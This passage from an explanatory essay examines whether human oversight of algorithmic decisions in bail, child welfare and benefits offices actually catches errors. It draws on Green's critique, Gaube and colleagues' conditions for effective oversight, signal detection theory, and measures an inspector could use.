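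Judges, in contrast, often depart from the algorithm, but Green argues that this is usually harmful. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently detained defendants despite recommendations to release them. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A judge who detains more people than the algorithm recommends isn't necessarily making more mistakes, because the algorithm may be wrong and the judge may have information that the algorithm doesn't use. The difference in how judges treat Black and white defendants with the same score is harder to justify, although it too could partly reflect facts missing from the score.

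The Dane County bail experiment described earlier suggests that overriding an algorithm isn't always harmful, because the formula alone would probably have made worse decisions. The formula's backers also stress that judges don't have to follow it.

Two state supreme court rulings support Green's claim that human oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. Courts in Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing, provided the judges kept their discretion. The Wisconsin court acknowledged that its state's tool, COMPAS, was imperfect. If judges can't tell when a score is wrong, their discretion protects defendants much less than the courts assumed.

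Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made a similar argument about a child welfare tool that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years because of abuse or neglect. Staff see the tool's score when they decide whether to investigate a report about a family. The county said the tool would have few, if any, unintended harmful effects because staff would use their own discretion. This claim depends on how staff behave, so only evidence about their decisions can support it.

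Elish calls the shift of accountability to front-line staff a moral crumple zone. A benefits official who confirms a wrong fraud score has formally made the decision, so the agency and the software company can both blame that official. But a court may not accept that argument, as the Florida verdict against Tesla shows.

Green's argument about false reassurance depends on the claim that people can't do the task. If the officials in a particular office do catch most of the errors, the public is right to feel reassured about that office. But Green also argues that governments shouldn't use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or doesn't suit the decision, even with human oversight.

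As an alternative, Green proposes "institutional oversight." Before using an algorithm for an important decision, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would put the burden of proof on the agency instead of the official. The oversight would still need to be checked again later, because staff may do well in a trial and less well after a year of routine work.

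### When people catch the errors

The child-welfare tool also provides a well-known counterexample to Green's claim. A 2020 evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which Green cites, found that staff were able to override many of the tool's errors. The staff were public employees making real decisions about families, so the result may be more relevant to government than experiments with students or online workers.

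The finding shows that oversight can work, but not that it usually does. Judging whether staff improved the decisions overall would also require knowing how often they changed correct scores. The tool is also old by current AI standards, and a single risk score is much easier to question than a long, fluent report from a language model.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also notes cases in which operators identified an automated system's errors, but it reports inconsistent benefits from training and from showing people the system's confidence. Together with the evidence in earlier sections, this makes it hard to defend a blanket claim that human oversight works or that it doesn't. People catch errors in some offices and not in others, and a law that only requires a person to be present treats all these offices the same.

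### Conditions for effective oversight

Gaube and colleagues offer the most developed reply to Green. They accept that oversight can become symbolic and create an illusion of control, but argue that organisations can design it to work. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly defines effective oversight as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (EDPS, 2025).

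This test is stricter than asking whether an official signed the decision. Gaube and colleagues set out conditions the overseer needs to notice a problem and act on it. The table applies them to the benefits office.

| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The right information is available | The official sees the fraud score but not the claimant's file |
| The overseer notices it | A warning about outdated income data appears on a page that officials rarely open |
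| The overseer interprets it correctly | The official takes a detailed explanation as proof that the score is reliable |
| The overseer is able to act | Only a manager can clear a flagged claim |
| Acting is feasible in the circumstances | Stopping a payment takes one click, but clearing a claim takes 40 minutes of paperwork |

A failure at any of these points can make the others useless. An official who spots every wrong score but can't clear a claim has no more control over the payment than one who spots none. More training would not help that official, although it is one of the easiest remedies for an agency to document.

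People also need to know what they are supposed to check. In the workshops where people checked an AI system's grades, Faas and colleagues told participants that university rules required human oversight and asked them to consider how they would do it. Participants identified a clear understanding of their role and tasks as one of their main needs. Some preferred to focus on borderline answers or the AI's known weaknesses instead of checking every grade. A law that only requires a person to check leaves that person to decide what to focus on.

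Some problems are invisible in a single case. Suppose the software flags 12% of claims from immigrants and 6% of claims from everyone else, although fraud is equally common in both groups. An official who reads the flagged claims one at a time may find a plausible reason for suspicion in each. Only someone who compares the rates for the two groups can see the difference.

Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into layers. Front-line staff can correct individual results, developers or managers can monitor patterns and change the system, and compliance officers can enforce legal duties. This overlaps with Green's proposal, because Green's criticism concerns the official who reviews each case. Both approaches require the organisation to take responsibility for things that official can't control.

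The framework is a guide to designing oversight and doesn't provide evidence that oversight works. Gaube and colleagues applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it helped expose unclear roles and missing support, but they did not test whether following it reduced harm. They also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made up of many interacting AI agents. Limits on what these systems can do may need to be set before they are used.

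### Why more suspicion isn't the same as better judgement

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this idea to inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. In signal detection theory, how well a person can tell wrong answers from right ones is separate from how readily they reject an answer.

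Imagine that each AI answer looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong answers look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects every answer above some threshold of suspicion. If the levels of suspicion in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the distance between the two averages is:

*d*′ = *z*(correction rate) − *z*(false override rate)

Here, *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer with a *d*′ of zero can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theorists usually call *d*′ "sensitivity", which is different from the sensitivity of a screening test.

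The table shows four hypothetical reviewers who each check 1,000 yes-or-no answers from an AI system that gets 100 of them wrong. The first three are equally good at telling wrong answers from right ones but have different thresholds for judging an answer wrong.

| Reviewer | *d*′ | Correction rate | False override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rarely rejects an answer | 1.4 | 17% | 1% | 92 |
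| Moderately suspicious | 1.4 | 40% | 5% | 105 |
| Very suspicious | 1.4 | 71% | 20% | 209 |
| Moderately suspicious but better informed | 2.5 | 80% | 5% | 65 |

The very suspicious reviewer catches over four times as many errors as the one who rarely rejects an answer, but ends up with more than twice as many errors overall. The better-informed reviewer catches the most errors without rejecting more correct answers than the moderately suspicious one.

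This gives a way to judge the parts of Article 14. Better information about the system's limits should help people tell errors from right answers, whereas a reminder about automation bias may only make them more suspicious. Warnings worked better than that in some earlier experiments, but an agency can't tell which effect a reminder has had unless it measures both rates.

Where to set the threshold is a decision about values, which the theory doesn't settle and which shouldn't be left to each official's temperament. In the benefits office, leaving a wrong fraud score in place could mean that a family can't pay its rent, while wrongly clearing a claim costs the state some money. An agency that considers the first mistake much worse might reasonably prefer a reviewer who is quick to doubt the scores, even if that reviewer makes more errors in total.

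### What an inspector could measure

An inspector could check oversight by using a form to confirm that an office has a named overseer, a training record and an override button. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the difficulty of choosing between simple checklists, which may not be effective, and tests with real overseers, which take far more resources. A reasonable compromise would be to use a checklist for every office and test overseers in the offices where a mistake would do the most harm.

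The correction rate is the most direct measure of whether people catch errors, but measuring it requires cases with known answers. The inspector could use old claims that the office has already investigated fully, or plant errors among current ones. Giving 20 officials five wrong scores each would provide 100 tests. If the officials corrected 40 and were about equally skilled, the office's true correction rate would probably be between 31% and 50%. That is precise enough to distinguish a working safeguard from one that catches almost no errors, but not to rank the officials.

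The inspector also needs to include correct scores to measure false overrides. Counting overrides alone can be misleading, because offices with the same override rate can end up with very different numbers of errors. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 scores, of which 50 are wrong, and each overrides 50. If one office corrects 40 wrong scores and wrongly changes 10 correct ones, it ends up with 20 errors. If the other corrects five and wrongly changes 45, it ends up with 90.

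A single test of human oversight when a system is new isn't enough. In the opinion piece *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) draws on his own research, in which people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers. When the system later made mistakes, they were less able to detect even obvious ones. Spatola recommends testing whether officials can still spot failures after repeated use, and monitoring for over-reliance once a system is in place.

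Time per case is easier to measure and limits what review can achieve. An official with seven working hours and 210 claims has two minutes for each. If it takes 10 minutes to read a file properly, the official can read at most 42 files, or 20% of them. Unless something helps the official choose the files most likely to contain errors, even a skilled and motivated official will correct at most about 20% of the errors that are visible only in the file. An inspector could calculate this limit from staffing figures alone. Having enough time doesn't guarantee effective review, because an official may not use it well.

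Written rules partly determine whether an official has the authority to override a score, but the inspector should also check what happens when an official uses it. This includes whether an official can clear a flagged claim alone or needs a manager's agreement, and how often managers reverse officials' decisions. It would also help to ask an official to override a score while the inspector watches. If that takes much longer than accepting the score, the office has made it easier to accept scores.

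The consequences of refusing are the hardest to see from outside. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. An inspector could read the criteria for bonuses and promotions, compare the appraisals of staff who override often with those of staff who rarely do, and interview officials without their managers present. A difference in appraisals wouldn't prove that the office punishes disagreement, since some of those who override often may be wrong more often. The inspector could check this against the test results. If officials who correctly override the software still receive worse appraisals because they close fewer claims, their authority to refuse depends on their willingness to accept those appraisals.
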